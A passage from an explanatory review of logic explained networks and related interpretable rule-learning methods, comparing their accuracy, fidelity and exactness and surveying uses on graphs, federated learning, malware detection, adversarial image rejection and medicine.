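TELL loses almost no accuracy, and on the intensive care data its formulas match its predictions far better than the entropy-based network's formulas match that network's predictions. This is the strongest published case for building logic into the head. The results also suggest that a nearly linear head can capture almost everything in the four benchmarks, so a task with strong interactions between concepts would be a harder test for TELL.

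The entropy-based network's 41% on MNIST is hard to reconcile with the 99.63% that Barbiero and colleagues reported. Its standard error is more than eight points, so the runs must have varied widely. The settings may explain the gap. For instance, a limit on the number of minterms would remove whole digits from the formula. The new CUB scores are more helpful because they use one stated measure for all the networks. They show that the entropy-based network still beats the μ network, which the original scores couldn't establish.

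A useless model can also have high fidelity. In a variant of TELL that keeps the weights positive in a different way, fidelity on CUB was 99.09%, but accuracy fell to 0.51%, about what guessing among 200 species would give.

A synthetic test shows the benefit of learned thresholds. The data had five random features between 0 and 1, and the true rule was (x₁ > 0.5 ∧ x₂ > 0.2) ∨ (x₁ > 0.5 ∧ x₃ > 0.7). The best TELL run recovered it almost exactly, with 0.48 in place of 0.5. The best entropy-based run returned only x₁ > 0.50, because that method always uses a threshold of 0.5. This rule is still right 93% of the time, but the entropy-based formulas averaged 59%, so most runs probably produced worse rules.

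### Networks made of ANDs and ORs

In August 2025, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, presented a network whose hidden units are ANDs and whose output units are ORs. It has the shape of a DNF formula before training starts. Each weight lies between −1 and 1. A weight of 0.8 means that the unit treats the concept as necessary with probability 0.8, and a weight of −0.8 means the same for its absence. An AND unit with positive weights A computes

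AND = a · Πⱼ (1 − Aⱼ(1 − cⱼ))

where Π means multiplying over all concepts, and a negative weight contributes the factor 1 − |Aⱼ|cⱼ instead. The bias a is the probability that any necessary conditions missing from the data also hold. An OR unit with weights O computes

OR = 1 − (1 − o) · Πⱼ (1 − Oⱼcⱼ)

where o is the probability that the class holds for some reason missing from the data.

Suppose an AND unit for the yellow-headed blackbird has weights of 0.9 for yellow forehead, 0.8 for black primary colour and −0.1 for striped wing, with a = 1. A yellow warbler with plain wings has a yellow forehead but not a black primary colour, so the unit outputs 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Rounding the weights to 1, 1 and 0 turns the unit into "yellow forehead ∧ black primary colour", which outputs 0 for the warbler.

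Training such a network is difficult because multiplying many numbers below 1 gives a result close to zero, and the training signal shrinks with it. With random starting weights, each factor averages 0.75, so a unit's average output over CUB's 108 concepts would be 0.75¹⁰⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Perreault and colleagues tried tabular problems with at most 40 features. They started with 128 candidate rules and, after every pass through the data, replaced those that had stopped learning with new random rules.

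The weights then have to become −1, 0 or 1. The procedure starts from the output layer and rounds one weight at a time, strongest first. It compares the loss with that weight at 0 and at full strength, and keeps the better value. Afterwards it retrains the remaining continuous values and removes any weight that doesn't help. This rounding makes the method much slower than competing methods, since every decision requires another pass over the data.

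The table compares the result with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which also uses AND and OR units but adds up their outputs with learned weights at the end.

| Dataset | Neural Logic Network, F1 | Rules × average size | RRL, F1 | RRL rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 8.0 × 3.0 | 100 | 313.6 |
| Chess endgames | 99.31 | 9.2 × 5.6 | 99.47 | 461.8 |
| Kidney disease | 98.08 | 6.8 × 2.5 | 98.91 | 35.0 |
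| Monk's problem 2 | 79.22 | 18.6 × 5.7 | 95.26 | 101.0 |
| Adult income | 65.38 | 69.2 × 22.5 | 80.31 | 2,855.2 |
| Balance scale | 53.75 | 71.8 × 5.1 | 78.84 | 169.2 |

On tic-tac-toe, the network found exactly the eight winning lines. The weighted sum in RRL reaches the same accuracy with about 40 times as many rules, and nobody could learn the game from them. But the pure logic network loses 15 to 25 points where no short rule gives the answer. The clearest case is the balance scale, which tips toward the side with the larger product of weight and distance. ANDs and ORs can compare these products only by listing cases. The income rules are also long, with roughly 1,560 conditions in total.

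With true/false inputs, weights of −1, 0 and 1, and biases fixed at a = 1 and o = 0, the network's equations are identical to ordinary logic. In practice the biases stay fractional. For example, if two rules have biases of 0.3 and 0.4, o is 0 and the cut-off is 0.5, neither rule reaches the cut-off alone, but together they give 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58 and the network predicts the class. A reader therefore needs both the rules and the biases to work out the network's predictions.

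Retraining can change these rules too. In one preliminary run on tic-tac-toe, the network replaced the rules for ×'s two diagonal wins with rules requiring a diagonal without any ○. Both versions are correct for the finished games in the data, but a beginner would learn different things from them.

### Why rounding the weights can lose the rule

Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, study a related network with inputs of −1 and 1. One of their AND units has weights of −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. By its equation, the unit stays on as long as the absolute weights of the mismatched inputs add up to less than 3, half the largest absolute weight. It therefore stays on if only one of the three inputs with weights of ±2 is mismatched, but turns off if two are.

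The usual conversion keeps every weight above some cut-off and raises it to full strength. For this unit, its best result is a single rule requiring all five inputs to match, which is stricter than the unit. Baugh and colleagues instead split the unit into three rules, each with both strong inputs and two of the weak ones. Together, the three rules give the same output as the unit on every possible input. The method searches for minimal sets much as TELL does, and its running time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs the unit uses.

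On a mushroom dataset, F1 fell by 0.316 with the usual conversion and by 0.029 with the splitting method. On a model of yeast cell division, the drops were 0.159 and 0.007. Splitting did slightly worse than the usual conversion on forest cover types (0.043 against 0.036), where a neural network supplied the inputs and they weren't strictly true or false. The OR layer's inputs aren't strictly true or false on any dataset, because the AND units feed it values between −1 and 1. Baugh and colleagues still round its weights in the usual way, without any guarantee.

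### Logic heads on bird photographs

*LogicCBMs* presents the best-documented recent logic head on CUB. Each unit in its logic layer receives two concepts and learns which of 16 logic gates to apply. The model uses smooth versions of the gates so that they can be trained. For example, XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and the other is 0, and 0 when both are 0 or both are 1. A final linear layer adds up the gate outputs for each species.

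| Head | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| Logic gates, then a weighted sum | 81.13% |
| Weighted sum of concepts | 75.20% |
| Ordinary multilayer network | 72.63% |
| Weighted sum, concepts rounded during training | 63.57% |

The six-point gain over the linear head is substantial, though its cause is less clear. When the experimenters kept only eight simple gates, accuracy fell to 63.32%, which they take as evidence that a variety of gates matters. But those eight included gates that pass a concept through unchanged, and the linear head reaches 75.20% using only unchanged concepts. Something other than the missing gates, such as too few units or a harder training problem, must explain part of the drop.

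The model also has no Boolean formula for a species, because its last step is a weighted sum. A reader sees the gates with the largest weights, such as "grey primary colour XOR olive belly" for the grasshopper sparrow. The experimenters paired concepts at random because this worked as well as learning the pairs, so grey and olive may share a gate by chance. The model recovered the three reported rules without error on synthetic images of cubes and cones, where logical rules defined the classes and each gate output was a class.

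These percentages aren't comparable with the entropy-based network's 93%, because that model used a different image network. The new model scored only 64% in its comparison with the ψ network, even though both received true concept labels instead of an image network's estimates. If the true labels were identical for all birds of a species, a good head should classify nearly every bird correctly, so the experiment probably used the original labels for each photograph. Those labels are noisy, and Saralajew and colleagues note that a single annotator supplied them for each image.

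De Santis and colleagues are more doubtful about Boolean heads. With many concepts, they report, algebraic expressions beat rigid Boolean rules by up to 65%. A likely reason is that a single wrong concept score can make a long AND false. Their own model keeps a small set of expressions and uses a neural network to choose one for each image. The chosen expression is readable and exact, but the choice comes from the image itself, and no formula explains it. (The model in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) likewise stores learned logic rules and has a neural network pick one for each prediction.)

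### Proofs about an ordinary network

A constraint solver can give a guarantee without changing the network. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compute abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of values from a given input that forces the network's answer, whatever the other values are. The set is minimal, so removing any value would break the guarantee.

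The method starts with all the input values fixed and tries to free them one by one. Each time, a solver checks whether any setting of the freed values could change the class. If none could, the method leaves that value out of the explanation. The solver can check this because a ReLU network can be written as linear equations plus one on/off variable for each hidden neuron. The result depends on the order in which the values are freed, so one prediction can have several correct explanations, and the method may not find the shortest.

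Gomes and colleagues first propagate ranges through the network to avoid some of the slow solver calls. In their small example, x₁ can lie between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The first class's score is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, and the second's is their difference. For the input (0.7, 0.2), the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class.

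When x₂ is released, the hidden neurons range over 0.9 to 1.2 and 0.2 to 0.5, so the first score is at least 1.1 and the second at most 1.0. The first class always scores higher, so x₂ isn't needed. Releasing x₁ instead gives overlapping score ranges of 0.2 to 1.4 and −0.3 to 0.9, so the solver has to check whether the first class still always scores higher. At x₁ = 0 the two scores tie at 0.2, so x₁ has to stay fixed and the explanation is x₁ = 0.7.

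Even when the ranges can't decide the answer alone, they can still speed up the solver, because a neuron whose range is entirely positive or negative no longer needs its on/off variable. For a digit classifier with six layers of eight neurons, the average time per image fell from about 460 seconds to 126. On a smaller set of digit images, it fell from 19.5 seconds to 2.1. Very small networks became slower, because computing the ranges took longer than the solver had taken without them. All these networks are tiny by current standards, and two minutes is a long time to wait for an explanation of one image.

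The guarantee covers a single prediction and inputs that share the listed values, and is not a rule for the class. It also covers every combination within the allowed ranges, including impossible ones such as a patient whose age is both high and low, unless someone adds a constraint to exclude them. Covering impossible combinations can make the explanation longer than a doctor would need.

### What the entropy approach keeps

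| Approach | What is exact | Length | Accuracy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based network | nothing guaranteed | usually 3 to 4 literals, 50 on MNIST | close to an ordinary network | ordinary |
| TELL | each output, for true/false inputs | can grow exponentially | close to the LENs | ordinary, with extra penalties |
| Neural Logic Network | the whole formula, if biases are 0 or 1 | 24 conditions for tic-tac-toe, about 1,560 for income | high if a short rule exists | difficult, slow rounding |
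| LogicCBM | individual gates, for true/false inputs | no single formula | 81% on CUB | ordinary |
| Solver | one prediction at a time | up to every input | unchanged | none needed |

The entropy-based network keeps its ordinary hidden layers, so it can learn XOR or a nine-sign score without anyone choosing the number of rules in advance. It can also train all the classes together with a softmax, which TELL's proof rules out. Its formula can be much simpler than the function it describes. For the nine-sign score, an entropy-based network could give a rough three-concept rule and still predict with all nine signs, while TELL has to produce the full formula or prune away part of the model. The rough rule is useful as a summary, but TELL is better for someone who needs to know exactly when the model will raise an alarm, at least while the list of sets is short enough to read.

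A solver could check an entropy-based network too, so the choice may not have to be so stark. Once training ends, the relevance scores are constants, so the entropy layer becomes an ordinary linear layer and the whole head is a ReLU network. The solver could fix the concepts in a minterm and search for values of the other concepts that turn the class off. For the invented blackbird network with the formula "yellow forehead", it would return a bird with a yellow forehead and no black plumage. If no such combination existed for a minterm, the search would prove that minterm sufficient for every input, not only for the birds in the data. Checking one species' raw output would involve only its own ten or so hidden neurons and the layers after them, which is within the size that Gomes and colleagues handled. Checking the final prediction would mean comparing all 200 species, which could be far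 slower.

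## Where have these networks been used, and did the rules hold up?

Researchers have tried logic explained networks on molecules, malware, hospital contacts and gene activity, among other things. All of these were experiments on stored data rather than reports from a working clinic or company. They still usefully go beyond the standard benchmarks, because in one nobody supplied the concepts, and in another a security expert read the rules.

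### Graph neural networks

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* describes the four steps by which GLGExplainer imitates a graph neural network with an entropy-based LEN:

1. An existing tool, PGExplainer, scores how much each connection in a graph mattered to the prediction. Keeping only the high scores leaves a few separate fragments.
2. A small graph network turns each fragment into a list of ten numbers, so that similar fragments get similar lists.
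3. The system learns a few reference points among these lists and assigns each fragment to the nearest one. The fragments around one reference point form a cluster, and each cluster is a concept. The concept is true for a graph if any of the graph's fragments belongs to that cluster.
4. The LEN learns to predict the graph network's answer from these concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts | Fidelity | Learned rule |
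|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial graphs, some with a house, grid or wheel shape attached | 6 | 96% | class 1 if at least two of the three shapes are present |
| 4,337 molecules, mutagenic or not | 2 | 81% | mutagenic if it contains a nitro group (NO₂) |
| 1,760 contact networks around a doctor or nurse | 4 | 85% | one profession if P₀ ∨ P₁ ∨ P₃, the other if P₂ |

The fidelity is the LEN's, not the formula's. P₀ to P₃ are clusters of contact patterns.

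In the artificial graphs, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three shapes. The learned rule also includes graphs with all three. This contradicts the definition but correctly describes the graph network, which misclassified every training graph with all three shapes. No test graph had all three, so the network's 99% test accuracy did not reflect this fault, but someone who knew the definition could find it by reading the rule.

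The rule for molecules agrees with established chemistry, since nitro groups are a known sign of mutagenicity. Chemists also associate three or more fused rings with mutagenicity, but the rule can't include them because the system had only two clusters, one for nitro groups and one for everything else. Both clusters scored 100% for purity, the share of fragments with the cluster's most common label. This score was easier to reach because every fragment that matched no known pattern received the same label, "Others".

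A cluster also has no name until a person looks at examples and gives it one. For the artificial graphs, the nine-clause formula for class 1 includes P₄ ∧ P₃ and P₅ ∧ P₁. Among the clusters P₁, P₃, P₄ and P₅, it contains every pair except P₃ with P₅, which suggests that those two clusters hold the same shape. Another cluster, P₂, holds fragments that already contain two or more shapes. Somebody has to notice all this before nine clauses become "at least two shapes". In the hospital data, about 22% of the fragments in an average cluster didn't have its most common label, so any short name for a cluster would misdescribe some of its contents. (The labels were strict, and two slightly different contact patterns counted as different.)

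The designers named the clusters themselves and compared the rules with textbook chemistry and common beliefs about how doctors and nurses spend their time. They don't report any check by a chemist or hospital staff.

The GLGExplainer paper didn't test a simpler rule learner on the clusters either. Six true/false concepts have only 64 combinations, so a small decision tree might have done just as well. According to the appendix, without the entropy penalty, the entropy layer essentially extracts formulas from a truth table. The results therefore support the extraction procedure but provide little evidence that the layer chooses concepts well.

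In one of its experiments, the LEN still imitated the graph network well when a fragment could belong partly to several clusters, but its formulas had less than half the fidelity they had when each fragment was forced into one cluster. This is what one would expect if rounding graded scores makes formulas and networks disagree.

### Merging rules from ten clients

In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client trains on its own records and sends only the updated model to a server, which averages the updates. In *LR-XFL*, Zhang and Yu (2023) gave each of ten clients an entropy-based network and had them send their formulas too.

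The server has to decide whether to join the clients' formulas with AND or OR. OR makes sense for digits, because no image is both a 3 and a 5. Bird attributes can occur together, so two incomplete descriptions of a species may work better with AND. To decide, each client counts how often pairs of concepts appear together in its rules without a NOT. It then calculates

D = Σᵢ pᵢᵢ / Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the count for concepts i and j, and pᵢᵢ counts the rules that contain concept i. If every rule has only one concept without a NOT, as with digits, D is 1. For the single rule "all-purpose bill ∧ brown crown", it is 2/4. The client votes for OR if D is above 0.9, or if a similar measure based on negated concepts is above 0.8, and the server follows the majority. It then searches for the combination of client formulas that scores best on its own validation data. Clients whose formulas it uses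 more often get more weight in the shared network.

Zhang and Yu illustrate the merging with Swainson's warbler. The last column of the table is a reconstruction from their scores:

| Source | Rule | Score | Hits, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients 2, 4 and 9 | notched tail ∧ ¬bill shorter than head | 66.50% | 1, 4 |
| Client 8 | all-purpose bill ∧ brown crown ∧ ¬white throat | 59.66% | 1, 8 |
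| Server | both rules joined with AND | 100% | 1, 0 |

The example shows that the instability of the formulas can be useful. The clients' networks used different concepts, so each rule excluded birds that the other accepted. Combining the rules with OR instead of AND lowered the average score for all the bird rules from 90.67% to 76.29%.

However, the perfect score for the warbler is based on a single photograph. Zhang and Yu define rule accuracy as the share of correct yes-or-no answers, but their figures instead match the average of the F1 scores for "in the species" and "not in the species", to the second decimal. The printed fidelities differ by multiples of 1/590, so the test set apparently had 590 photographs. With that many photographs, one hit and four false alarms give F1 scores of 33.3% and 99.7%, which average to 66.5%.

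The fidelity figures, by contrast, seem to be plain counts of matching answers for each species, which makes them far too generous. The rule for the bronzed cowbird is a plain head, no all-purpose bill, and a bill that isn't about as long as the head. Its accuracy score of 51.42% corresponds to one hit and 33 errors, yet its reported fidelity is 94.41%. Zhang and Yu also trained an ordinary entropy-based network on the pooled bird data and report a fidelity of 99.71%. Barbiero and colleagues' earlier figure of 99.86% is close to this, which makes it more likely that theirs is a plain count too.

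Zhang and Yu did compare their rules with a simpler learner. Each client trained a decision tree, and the server kept the best one. These are the rule scores in percent:

| Dataset | Merged rules | Best client's tree |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST parity | 99.95 | 99.71 |
| CUB | 90.67 | 87.87 |
| V-Dem | 93.08 | 92.52 |
| MIMIC-II | 65.15 | 67.80 |

The merged rules lead by about a quarter of a point on average, although each tree was trained on only a tenth of the clients' data. The gap on MIMIC-II could easily be due to chance, because the test set contained at most about 180 of the 1,776 patients left after cleaning.

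On V-Dem, the rule for a non-electoral democracy is "no free and fair elections". It matched the shared network's answer on every test record, so the rule alone would have answered that question equally well on those records.

Zhang and Yu shuffled labels at some of the clients holding bird photographs to test how well the server handled bad data. The merged rules stayed fairly accurate until the noise affected 60% of the clients. At 80%, the best single tree did better than the merged rules. The server rejects bad rules automatically by testing them on clean data. Zhang and Yu suggest that experts could also inspect and correct the rules at the server, but no expert did so in the experiments.

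(Another design divides up the samples instead, using a router to distribute them among several entropy-based networks, each with formulas for its own share.)

### Malware

In *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024) used the 800,000 labelled files in EMBER, a collection of data on Windows program files. Half of the labelled files are malicious. The concepts are true/false properties such as "has a digital signature". Anthony and colleagues don't specify which type of LEN they trained, so the results may not apply to the entropy-based network.

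Their main change was to the choice of minterms. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files, and two minterms that never cover the same file:

| Minterm | Malicious files covered | Harmless files covered | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 65% | 80% |
| B | 100 | 0 | 55% | 100% |

Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious. The standard procedure ranks minterms by accuracy, so it places A above B despite A's 100 false alarms. The new procedure first keeps only minterms at least as precise as the network itself. If the network's precision is 92%, only B remains. The procedure then lowers the threshold in small steps as long as accuracy improves, and afterwards tries raising it in the same way.

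The search can stop too early. With steps of two points, the first step down, to 90%, adds no minterm, so accuracy doesn't improve and the search in that direction ends. Minterm A is left out, although adding it would raise accuracy from 55% to 70%. Stopping early is less likely with hundreds of minterms, because almost every step then adds a few more. The search also takes much less computation than trying every combination, which an earlier LEN for text classification did.

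In tests on 25,000 files with 5 to 30 concepts, the new procedure gave more accurate and more faithful formulas than the standard one, and they were similar in length or shorter. Joining the most frequent minterms gave the most accurate formulas, but they were far too long to read.

The full-scale results are for the network, not its formulas:

| Concepts given to the LEN | Accuracy | Harmless files flagged |
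|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.14% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 92.07% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 92.32% | 6.5% |
| all | 86.95% | 11.8% |

Among the opaque networks with both figures reported, the best reached 95% accuracy and flagged 4.8% of harmless files. The LEN comes close, but only if the concepts are selected first, which Anthony and colleagues did with a method based on decision trees. When given every concept, the LEN lost more than five points of accuracy, which they attribute partly to noise from converting the features to true/false values. This is disappointing because LENs are supposed to be good at choosing a few useful inputs themselves.

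The false alarms would also matter more in practice than in the test. If 100 of 10,000 files were malicious, the 1,000-concept version would catch about 91 of them and flag about 645 harmless files, or about seven false alarms for every malicious file caught. An opaque detector with a 4.8% false alarm rate would have a similar problem.

Most of the simpler, more readable methods did worse than the LEN. On 5,000 files, programs that learn descriptions in a formal logic reached 62 to 72% accuracy, while the LEN reached 87%. The LEN also beat most of the decision trees, but the best tree, which used 200 selected features, performed about as well. That tree is a serious alternative for someone who mainly wants readable rules.

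A cybersecurity expert did look at some of the rules. One example-level rule for malware was

high-entropy section ∧ ¬DLL ∧ ¬debug information

A high-entropy section contains data that looks random, often because it is compressed or encrypted, and a DLL is a library of code that programs share. The expert recognized a typical pattern of packed malware, which is compressed to hide its contents. Another rule combined missing debug information with a section that is both writable and executable, which the expert said malware can use to inject code into itself.

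The expert considered all the displayed rules meaningful. This is encouraging, but it is the only expert check in these applications, and it covers four rules for individual files rather than the formula for the whole class. A plausible rule can also be inaccurate. For example, legitimate installers are often compressed, and some have no signature. The rules didn't expose any fault in the data or the network.

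### Rejecting manipulated photographs

An attacker can change an image classifier's answer by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. The designers of the ψ, μ and ReLU networks tested whether rules extracted for bird species could catch such photographs. They trained an image network to predict both the species and its attributes, and rejected a photograph if the two predictions broke the rules. For instance, if an attack made the network classify a bobolink as a yellow-headed blackbird, the network might still predict no yellow forehead, which would break the rule for the blackbird.

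Rules from all three types of LEN improved the classifier's accuracy under attack. The ReLU network's rules protected the classifier best because they were the most detailed, but they also took longer to check. The experiment didn't include the entropy-based network. Its shorter rules would probably protect less, since an altered image would need to match fewer attributes to satisfy them.

The attack targeted only the species predictions. An attacker who knew about the rules could try to change the attributes as well, which would be a harder test. The designers didn't compare these rules with rules from a decision tree or a rule list, or ask a bird expert to check them. The filter only needs rules that relate attributes to species, so its success doesn't show that the rules explain how any network decides.

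### Medicine

*A robust mRNA signature obtained via recursive ensemble feature selection* used a LEN to look for rules predicting which patients with moderate-to-severe asthma respond to the drug omalizumab. The inputs were the activity levels of 28,402 genes, which the LEN converted into qualitative levels relative to healthy people. The study's main method selected genes first and then trained classifiers on them, whereas the LEN did both at once.

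With so many inputs, some short rules will fit by luck. Suppose there were 20 patients, ten of whom responded, and each gene was randomly high or low. There are about 1.6 billion rules that join two genes with AND, counting the versions with NOT. Each has a (3/16)¹⁰ chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so nearly 90 would do so by chance. A rule from this kind of data therefore needs testing on new patients.

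Some newer medical work uses other kinds of rule-based network. *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (2025) presents a model that rounds its concept scores before passing them through a series of logical layers. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Transparent Parkinson's Disease Screening* uses a network with 16 built-in concepts to screen for Parkinson's from force-sensor recordings. According to the paper, nobody has yet successfully validated entropy-based layers on this kind of data. One obstacle is that the entropy layer takes a single score for each concept and cannot represent changes over time, so somebody would first have to turn the recordings into concepts such as "uneven steps".
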